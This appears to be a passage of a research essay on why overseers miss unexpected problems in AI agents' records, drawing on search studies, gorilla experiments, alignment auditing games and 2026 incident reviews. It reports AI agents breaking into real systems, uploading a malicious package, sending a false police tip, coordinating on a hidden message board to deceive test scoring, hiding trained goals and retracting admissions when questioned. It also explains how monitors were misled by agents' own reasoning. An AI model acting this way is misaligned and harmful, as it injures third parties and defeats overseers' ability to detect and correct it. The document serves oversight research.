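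In 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, on what people learn from AI summaries compared with web results. In a typical experiment, people learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from one or the other and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who read the summary felt they had learned less deeply, and their advice was shorter and less original, even when the underlying facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the fact that people who read a summary don't have to find and combine sources themselves.

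The experiments test only part of the foraging prediction that quick answers lead people to cover more subjects and learn less about each. Participants did learn less deeply, but they had only one subject, so the results can't show whether people use the time they save to learn about other subjects.

Leung and Urminsky's chatbot study suggests that the narrowness doesn't come from the chat format alone. When their chatbot gave broader answers, it encouraged people to update their beliefs. Sharma and his colleagues found more slanted questions with a chat assistant. The two findings are consistent if people ask more slanted questions when they chat but a system can partly offset this with broader answers. It is still unclear how well that works outside an experiment, with a commercial assistant whose makers want short, direct answers.

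### Whether follow-up questions widen a search

Blair and Maron's lawyers revised every request several times, many of them ten or more times, and each revision added relevant documents. But for the roughly 30% of requests that they revised substantially, recall averaged only 24%, not significantly different from the overall 20%, and precision was 62%, against 79% overall. This comparison may understate the value of revising, since the lawyers probably made substantial revisions to the requests that had begun worst. Still, they could revise without limit and stopped when they were satisfied, having found about a quarter of the relevant documents for these requests.

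With a chat assistant, Ruth can react to each answer at once instead of sending a paralegal back to search. Blair and Maron tested something similar on five requests by letting the lawyer search at the terminal. The lawyer's average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegal on the same requests. The lawyer did much better on one request (26% against 4%) and much worse on another (10% against 19%), and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The lawyer also had the advantage of having already read the documents the paralegal found. Five requests are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the lawyer still missed most of the relevant documents on average.

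The researchers' own searches show that follow-up questions can find much that earlier ones miss. One request concerned something the lawyers called "trap correction". While looking for missed documents, the researchers found some that used the term "wire warp", and then others that used "shunt correction system". They learned that the inventor was named Coxwell, and in his writings they found the term "Roman circle method". Searching for that phrase led them to tests in another city, where the reports used the name "air truck". Each step turned up a term that nobody could have guessed from the previous one, much as Bates describes in her account of berrypicking.

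This took more than 40 hours for one request, and the researchers stopped only because they ran out of time. They had decades of experience in information systems, but they also kept going because their job was to find what the lawyers had missed, while the lawyers had stopped when they believed they had enough. An assistant could follow such a trail in minutes if someone told it to assume that the first answer was incomplete. Even then, the trail would add only new search terms for the same subject, because all five names belonged to the device the lawyers had asked about at the start.

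## Tests in which a surprise was planted

### Knowing what there is to miss

Blair and Maron could only estimate what the lawyers had missed, because nobody knew how many relevant documents the collection held. An experimenter can avoid this problem by hiding something in the material before anyone searches it. If 20 people search and 15 don't find it, the miss rate is 75%. The hidden item can be almost anything. In *Don't blink* (2021), Kates, Perche and colleagues put either a misplaced medical finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who* into one of four written radiology reports to see whether doctors would notice.

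Software testers use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose Ruth's company plants 20 unusual practices in a set of transcripts, and reviewers find 15 of them along with six that nobody planted. If the reviewers also found three quarters of the real ones, there are eight in total and two are still unseen. But real practices may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case more than two remain.

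A planted surprise works only once per person. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of experiments on doctors, that people who have found one unexpected object start looking for others. A second planted object therefore tests how well they find something they half expect.

### A gorilla in the data

In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a video of a basketball game. About half of the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

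Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, hid a picture of a gorilla in a data set. They gave students invented figures for the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each person took on one day. Plotting steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only, "What do you conclude from the dataset?" Students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data.

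Among 33 students, those without hypotheses had 4.8 times the odds of finding the gorilla compared with those who had them (p = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. For example, if 25% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, or about 2.5 times the proportion. The students with hypotheses also seemed more likely to give up early, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

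The group with hypotheses was asked an open question at the end, but still noticed the planted surprise less often than the other group. A student who has just finished three tests can honestly answer that there is nothing else to conclude. Ruth's regular questions about double payments, late payments and total spending may have the same effect on her. She is also less likely than the students to discover something by accident, because they had the whole file in front of them.

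Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that the gorilla has nothing to do with the health data, just as a cloud shaped like a gorilla means nothing to a meteorologist. They compare the experimenters to magicians, who distract people and then reveal what they missed. Everyone fails to notice countless things, they argue, and most of them don't matter. They also argue that no one can look at data without a hypothesis, since even choosing a tool implies some idea of what there is to find.

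Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reply that distraction was what they meant to test. They used the gorilla only to check whether a student had plotted the data, a sensible first step in any analysis. They also think their critics stretch "hypothesis" to cover every expectation, when scientists use it for an idea they set out to test. Felin and colleagues reply again, in *Data bias* (2021), that data become relevant only in response to human questions and theories.

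The reply successfully defends the experiment, but the critics raise a problem that matters more for overseers. Everyone recognises a gorilla, but Ruth could read about a closed order with no hypothesis in mind and still see nothing odd. Yanai and Lercher themselves say that an explorer needs a detailed idea of what is normal. Their experiment measured only whether people looked at the data in the right form, so it probably makes open-ended looking seem more effective than it would be with agents' records.

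### Looking straight at it

Radiologists can miss large objects in a scan even though they know what a normal scan looks like. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it. The researchers also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed it.

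Later experiments used larger groups and more realistic surprises. When 699 anaesthetists and trainees worked through five surgical cases in an online survey, only 34 reported the gorilla's head in the last patient's chest X-ray. In another test, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, which 33 of them missed, and swollen lymph nodes, which 15 missed. Felin and colleagues' complaint about irrelevance does not apply to these findings, because they matter to a patient. Hults and colleagues caution that radiologists know they should report such incidental findings, so the mass may not have been entirely unexpected.

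A study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions suggests how much it helps to know what to look for. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the usual way missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average, so they missed only about 8% of patients. An overseer who learns about closed orders from a colleague would probably improve in the same way.

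Skill may help a little. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But Hults and colleagues report that standard tests of memory and attention hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. They suggest a second review by people with different expectations. Ruth's second reviewer could be the engineer who built the payment software.

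Tools that help with the main task can make people more likely to miss surprises. Surgeons and trainees in one experiment steered a camera through a model of a head, in which the experimenters had left a screw and an optic nerve in the wrong place. Of the 17 who saw an ordinary camera picture, 12 noticed at least one. The other 15, whose picture also had computer-drawn outlines of nerves and arteries, steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either surprise. The experiment was small, and such outlines made no difference in another experiment, which used a video of an operation. How busy people were did make a difference there. Three of the 39 viewers who had to count instrument movements noticed a forgotten swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. An assistant that takes work away from Ruth might therefore leave her more attention for surprises, unless she uses the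 time to ask more questions about payments.

The screw experiment also shows a weakness of open questions. Afterwards, the experimenters asked, "Did you notice anything unusual?" and only 4 of the 32 participants reported something. The total rose to 13 as the questions became more specific, ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Some people may have said yes only because the question suggested it. Others had probably seen the screw but not thought of it as unusual.

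### Teams that audited a model with a hidden goal

AI developers use the same design to test whether they can find faults in a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault, and other teams try to discover what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a form of reward hacking and to keep that goal secret. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

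What auditors can find depends heavily on their access. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, about models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who could only send messages to the models and read the replies could not identify them. Anthropic later found that, to win the game of Marks and colleagues, AI investigators needed interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model, and the ability to search the model's training data by meaning. An overseer's nearest equivalent to training data is the material that shaped what the agents did, such as their instructions and the notes they left for one another. Ruth would have found the closed orders in the notes file, whatever the paying agents' transcripts contained.

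Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the teams had an advantage that Ruth lacks. They knew the model was hiding something, so a series of ordinary answers would not have led them to stop before they found the goal or ran out of time. Blair and Maron's lawyers, by contrast, stopped because they thought they had enough.

Each person can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the surprise, as in the gorilla study. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill, so four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

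### Automated auditors and pooled results

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, addresses this by replacing the human auditors with AI agents, which can start the same game many times without remembering the answer. One agent, the investigator, played the game of Marks and colleagues and could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time. The investigators tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

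Pooling helps because different investigations may start from different ideas. If each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75), and four would be enough to reach about 42%. If Anthropic pooled ten or more, the gain was smaller than independent attempts would give. That would not be surprising, because investigators that share a model probably fixate on some of the same ideas, and whoever combines their reports still has to recognise the right one. The true rate may be lower than 42%, since Anthropic tested its agents on the same game it used to develop them.

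Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour of any kind, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The agent also found things nobody had planted, such as a tendency in Claude that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. That discovery is better evidence than any planted test that an agent can find a real surprise, but it doesn't show how many the agent missed.

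A third agent built tests for behaviours that a researcher had already described, and 88% of its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The three success rates measure different things, so the gap between 88% and 13% is only a rough guide, but it fits the brain-scan results, in which people did far better when they knew what to look for.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

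Marks and colleagues' game had only one hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours four times, using different training methods, in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers, need the right situation to appear. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to any of these behaviours.

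An investigator based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each of the 56 models and then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
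| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that put the first words of an answer in the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model writes the prompts. When the investigator had the same three techniques but had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text, the investigator never did so. The techniques therefore helped only when something else supplied a wide range of prompts.

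Making a model write the user's side worked especially well for one behaviour. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers had learned to do so from conversations with them, and when it had to invent a user, it often wrote one who claimed to work at Anthropic. That gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one training method and 14 of 16 with another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat. This is a way round Meno's problem, because the auditor could get the right situation to test from the model's output instead of having to think of it.

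The ready-made conversations had the opposite effect. Investigators that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those that didn't. Half of these investigators asked about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to avoid being shut down. Like the students with three hypotheses, they found less of what those ideas didn't cover. They recognised a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for investigators with chat alone. The summaries did help investigators find a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17. An overseer's assistant that opens with a list of highlights may likewise lead overseers to find some problems and miss others.

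Investigators sometimes had the evidence but didn't understand it. The summaries for one model described how it grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators took this for flattery. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. These cases are probably the nearest equivalents in language models to the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking an idea is easy but thinking of the right one among many is hard.

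Their benchmark did not pool the 16 runs, and its results show why pooling is not a complete answer. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, investigators who could only chat with it found the behaviour in one run out of 16. An auditor who received all 160 guesses from those runs would have the right answer in one of 16 lists and no obvious reason to prefer that list.

The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, investigators found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which group real faults resemble. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model.

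A test that counts only hits can also reward an auditor who suspects everything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by including two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of the harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

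### Faults that appear only in a situation nobody tried

An auditor can name the right fault and still not find it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to show a fault, such as failing to mention obvious risks, only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers. For each model they trained a twin without the fault. They then tried ten standard methods of drawing out hidden behaviour and collected 100 answers per model with each method. The faulty behaviour appeared no more often in the models trained to have it than in their twins.

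Their own method relies on the idea that a model quickly relearns what it already does. They train it briefly on plain examples of the suspected fault, and let only a small share of its parameters change (the numbers that training adjusts). They measure the result as

R = e(M_{t,p}, D) / e(M_{t,1}, D).

Here D is the set of examples, and e scores how strongly the model shows the fault. M_{t,p} is the model after t training steps in which a share p of the parameters could change, and M_{t,1} is the model when all of them could. If R is close to 1, a little training brings out the fault almost as well as full training does, which suggests that the model already had it.

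With p at 5%, all five faulty models picked up their fault faster than their twins did. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier, very large search had found prompts that made an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

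With this method, the auditor doesn't need to guess when a model misbehaves but must still guess what it does. The guess can be approximate. Examples of dismissing a company's safety checks were close enough for a model that was sceptical about AI laws. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. It would not have helped Ruth, because her agents learned about closed orders from a notes file while they worked, so the model they run on has no hidden habit to find.

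### Planted problems in agents' records

In all of these audits, an auditor who suspects something can ask the model a new question, change the situation and try again. But Ruth wants to know what 3,000 agents did last week, and those records are fixed. Her task is easier in one way, because nobody has to provoke the event, but the evidence may be spread over several agents, none of which did anything strange alone.

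*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do scientific research, comes closer to her task. It tested whether audit agents could identify corrupted claims in the traces that research agents leave. It also compared two groups of human scientists looking for planted errors. One group had only a paper and its code, while the other could question an audit agent about the analysis, ask it where the code carried out a step, or have it reproduce a finding. But the scientists could read a corrupted claim and then check it, and in her case no agent had claimed anything about closed orders. The scientists also knew that they were looking for errors.

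A full test of Ruth's position would hide a practice, such as the reuse of closed orders, among thousands of realistic transcripts. Overseers would carry out their ordinary duties with an assistant for a week, without a hint that anything was hidden, and then report what they had learned. A second group with clean transcripts would show how often overseers raise false alarms. The gorilla experiments kept people unaware but used only a single scan or data set, while the audits used AI systems but told the auditors there was something to find. An overseer's chance of discovering a hidden practice is therefore probably lower than the audits' success rates suggest, and nobody can calculate it from those rates.

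Companies could run such a test on their own staff, though after the first time, overseers would know that something might be planted. Airports accept the same limitation when their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, since the screeners know this happens. Later tests wouldn't fairly measure whether overseers can find a problem they don't suspect, but expecting planted practices would give them a reason to keep looking after a week of reassuring answers.

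## Reviews of agent records after the 2026 security incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI developers searched their own agents' records for real break-ins rather than planted ones. Their reports give dates, so readers can work out how long the evidence had been in the records before anyone asked about it.

### A question that came from another company

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a search of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. The company found suspicious transcripts on the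 first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

All three incidents came from exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

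The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months. Some of it was explicit. Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs, and its written reasoning in each one eventually included the conclusion that the system was real. None of the three victim organisations had raised an alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

Nobody had asked because the answer seemed to be known already. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and a model without internet access can't attack anyone outside. The formal theory wouldn't count this as unawareness. Anthropic's staff wanted sealed test environments, so they had presumably thought of models getting out, but the false belief that the environment was sealed made the question look pointless. Ruth would be in the same position if she had once thought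 of closed orders and someone had assured her that the payment software rejects them.

After OpenAI's disclosure reopened the question, Anthropic took about a day to answer it and urged other developers to run similar reviews. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also checked its own tests and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same day, describes automated monitors that the company ran over recent internal tests of unreleased models. The monitors found that models had used mistakes in the setup of test environments, but found no resulting break-ins to outside systems.

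### The right question and the wrong records

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth incident that Anthropic's first answer did not include. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about three months before the earliest of the other incidents.

The July question was the right one for this incident, and the search would probably have found the incident if it had covered the right records. But Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a huge number of transcripts, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

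The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had a connection, so the search relied on the same kind of belief that had just failed. A search for such errors should also cover runs that were believed to be offline.

The gap came to light because someone had to gather all the records for an outsider, not because anyone asked a cleverer question. Ruth could get the same benefit without suspecting anything. For example, she could list every group of agents that handles invoices and check that her assistant has transcripts from each. She would then see that it reads only transcripts from the agents that pay them.

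### A search of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, transcripts from training, and the logs of agents that work under other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

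Finding the four again is a useful check, much like recovering planted faults, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 60% of such incidents would catch all four about 13% of the time. The four were also alike, since all happened in exercises from one partner with an open connection nobody knew about, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search might be worse at spotting other kinds of incident.

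The result covers only the records that Anthropic searched, so it can miss what the company's models did in tests run by others. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, though the attack failed. Kumari also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. Anthropic's September report mentions the Mythos 5 attack but leaves it out of the analysis, and the search did not count it as a fifth incident, presumably because AISI held the transcripts.

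The word "severity" also limits the answer. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour, some of which occurred on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms it should not have submitted, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit in one of its tools. Anthropic considers these "significantly less severe" than the four break-ins, so its September statement may still be true.

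People affected by the behaviour may judge its seriousness differently. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it and almost three weeks after the company published the result of its wide search.

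The tip's transcript may not have been among the 481 million, the search may have skipped it because it wasn't a break-in, or it may have been on a list that nobody had reached. In each case, a reader of the September report could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened. Ruth would face the same risk if she asked whether anything as bad as last month's double payments had occurred. A truthful "no" would not rule out closed orders, and it is hard to judge whether a new practice is as bad as a known one.

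### What the tests before release had left out

Anthropic checks each model for bad behaviour before release, but says these checks "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

The answer was clear once the staff thought of such an exercise. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an AI auditor built the scenes and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly identified the scene as a simulation. Still, a test that produces a result this often would have been informative months earlier if someone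 had thought of it.

The staff had a similar gap in their view of training. One fault they identified was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. They had described milder forms in earlier documents about their models, but before the incidents they had not tracked it closely or measured it across training runs. When they did, they found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes of five models. The most common form, in about 42% of the flagged episodes, was an argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation.

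The company could have answered the question from its records all along. It had a name for the behaviour and examples of it, and lacked only a reason to count them. An overseer can therefore miss something important even after seeing a small instance of it. Ruth may have noticed one old order number in March and assumed it was a typing mistake.

Anthropic's report adds that other gaps probably remain in its tests. The company is extending the tests to cover runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. Each addition resembles something that had already gone wrong at Anthropic or OpenAI.

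### How an agent's own account affects what the reader notices

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. One monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, looks mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was inside a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

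Another experiment suggests that the evidence was fairly plain to a reader who didn't have the agent's own account of the run. The researchers showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

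This supports the worry that Ruth's assistant will accept her agents' description of closed orders as routine, and it does so more directly than any of the laboratory experiments. She could ask for a second reading without the agents' explanations, but that would not be enough by itself. In the incident with the unreleased research model, the same monitor probably flagged the problem only because the agent had written that it was causing harm. Without the written reasoning, it flagged nothing. The two readings catch different cases, so an overseer should want both.

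People also made the monitor's mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had regularly written that the internet was simulated. By September, the company had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness were involved, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. The July report had already criticised how far Mythos 5 went to upload its package, and the company was arranging an outside review. A less cautious company might have accepted the first explanation and never asked why the model ignored signs that the internet was real.

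### Interrupting the agent with a question

The researchers also questioned the models themselves. They cut off a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a person, and recorded the model's answer. This imitates an overseer who interrupts a run to ask what is going on.

Anthropic reports that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response than a pointed one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" It does not rank the two wordings, but anyone who uses only one will miss the response to the other.

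The timing of the question mattered more. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by around its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, at about its 1,400th. An overseer who asked at that point would almost always have heard that nobody outside was at risk, and would have had little reason to ask again.

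Follow-up questions did not reliably help either. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, 56% of the time it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

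The percentages come from replays of a single run by one unusually badly behaved model, so they may not be typical of agents. They are still a reason to be careful about the popular shortcut of asking an agent what it has been doing instead of reading its records. A separate assistant that reads the whole run can at least compare what the agent wrote early with what it wrote later.

### Three investigators and a message board

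OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, query its records. They spent six days on its premises over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

The attack had begun during a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the software can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in shared storage. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They cooperated on ways to deceive the program that scored the test. About 700 went on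 to join the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

An unofficial channel through which agents spread a method closely resembles Ruth's notes file. One difference is that OpenAI's investigators started with a known crime. By the time the three outsiders arrived, everyone knew about the attack, and OpenAI gave them entries from the message board on the first visit.

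Before starting, the reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question about what the agents did was broad enough to cover events nobody had in mind, so fixing the questions in advance did less harm than it might seem.

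The agreement excluded more than the questions did, and a company that sets the dates and subjects of an inquiry also limits which unexpected problems it can find. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists some of the exclusions. According to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not pursue either matter, or examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They also did not ask whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else.

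The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI assistants read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators designed 12 searches, or "sweeps", around their interests. Each sweep checked every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a person. The assistant explained each relevant entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another assistant read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, searched further in the transcripts, and wrote up the results. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

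The search for warnings to people found only three to six real cases in which an agent considered sending one, and none in which an agent did. Some agents thought warning people wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. So an overseer can't assume that agents will volunteer what she hasn't asked about, even when they describe it as wrong in their own reasoning.

### What changed as the records widened

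On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to look for a break-in, but it mostly finds what the searcher already expects.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They had an assistant look for the agents that wrote 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the assistant could identify the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test more thoroughly with about 300 such messages and identified the writers of a quarter. Allowing for missed matches, the company estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the activity. The investigators measured their coverage in time to ask for more, whereas Blair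 and Maron's lawyers learned only from a later experiment that they had 20%.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had chosen with a plain text search for the message board's location. Some were already in the first set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the test, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimate that they had only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

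| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | Signs of the intrusion | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | The same | Main kinds of message and the agents' attitude to rules, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | Use of the message board | Order of events, and how the attack grew out of projects to trick the scoring |

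The larger set let the reviewers see who had written and read each message, sort the messages by project, and follow each project over time. With a third of the activity, they could describe what the agents had done to Hugging Face but had much less idea why hundreds of agents had been working together.

The investigators had also misunderstood the name PHASEONE, which appeared often on the board and in the agents' reasoning. They took it for the first phase of a large joint project, but on the last visit they learned that it was the name of two agents. The first had started the board and named itself after its task. The second took over its work and organised a large part of what followed, sending roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

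An error like this can persist through any number of correct answers. Someone who believes that PHASEONE is a stage of a project will ask when it began and what it achieved, and an assistant can answer both questions without correcting the belief. They won't think to ask the more important question of who PHASEONE is. Better search would not have helped, because the investigators had the word from the beginning. They needed the agents' own transcripts to understand it.

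Ruth could easily adapt the test with 100 messages. She would take 100 random payments from the bank's list and ask whether the assistant holds the transcripts of every agent that worked on each one. For most payments, it would have the paying agent's transcript but not the preparing agent's. She would then know that her records were incomplete before she knew what was wrong in the missing part. The test needs a source other than the assistant, and the investigators used the message board.

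### More answers than anyone could read

The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the analysis was often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 sweeps, including those on large joint projects and on how the agents organised their teams, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis or include it.

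This problem is similar to that of the unasked question. If an assistant can't tell which of its findings matter, the overseer must know what to look for in a thousand pages. If the use of closed orders appeared on page 640 of a report on Ruth's agents, she might find it only if she already suspected it.

The investigators also tried an open question, asking an assistant to search all the transcripts for interesting phenomena of any kind. Many of its claims did not hold up when they checked them, but it did find examples of conflict between agents that they considered interesting. One rushed attempt with a model they distrusted isn't enough to judge the method, but it suggests that open questions can return real surprises, though the answers need a lot of checking.

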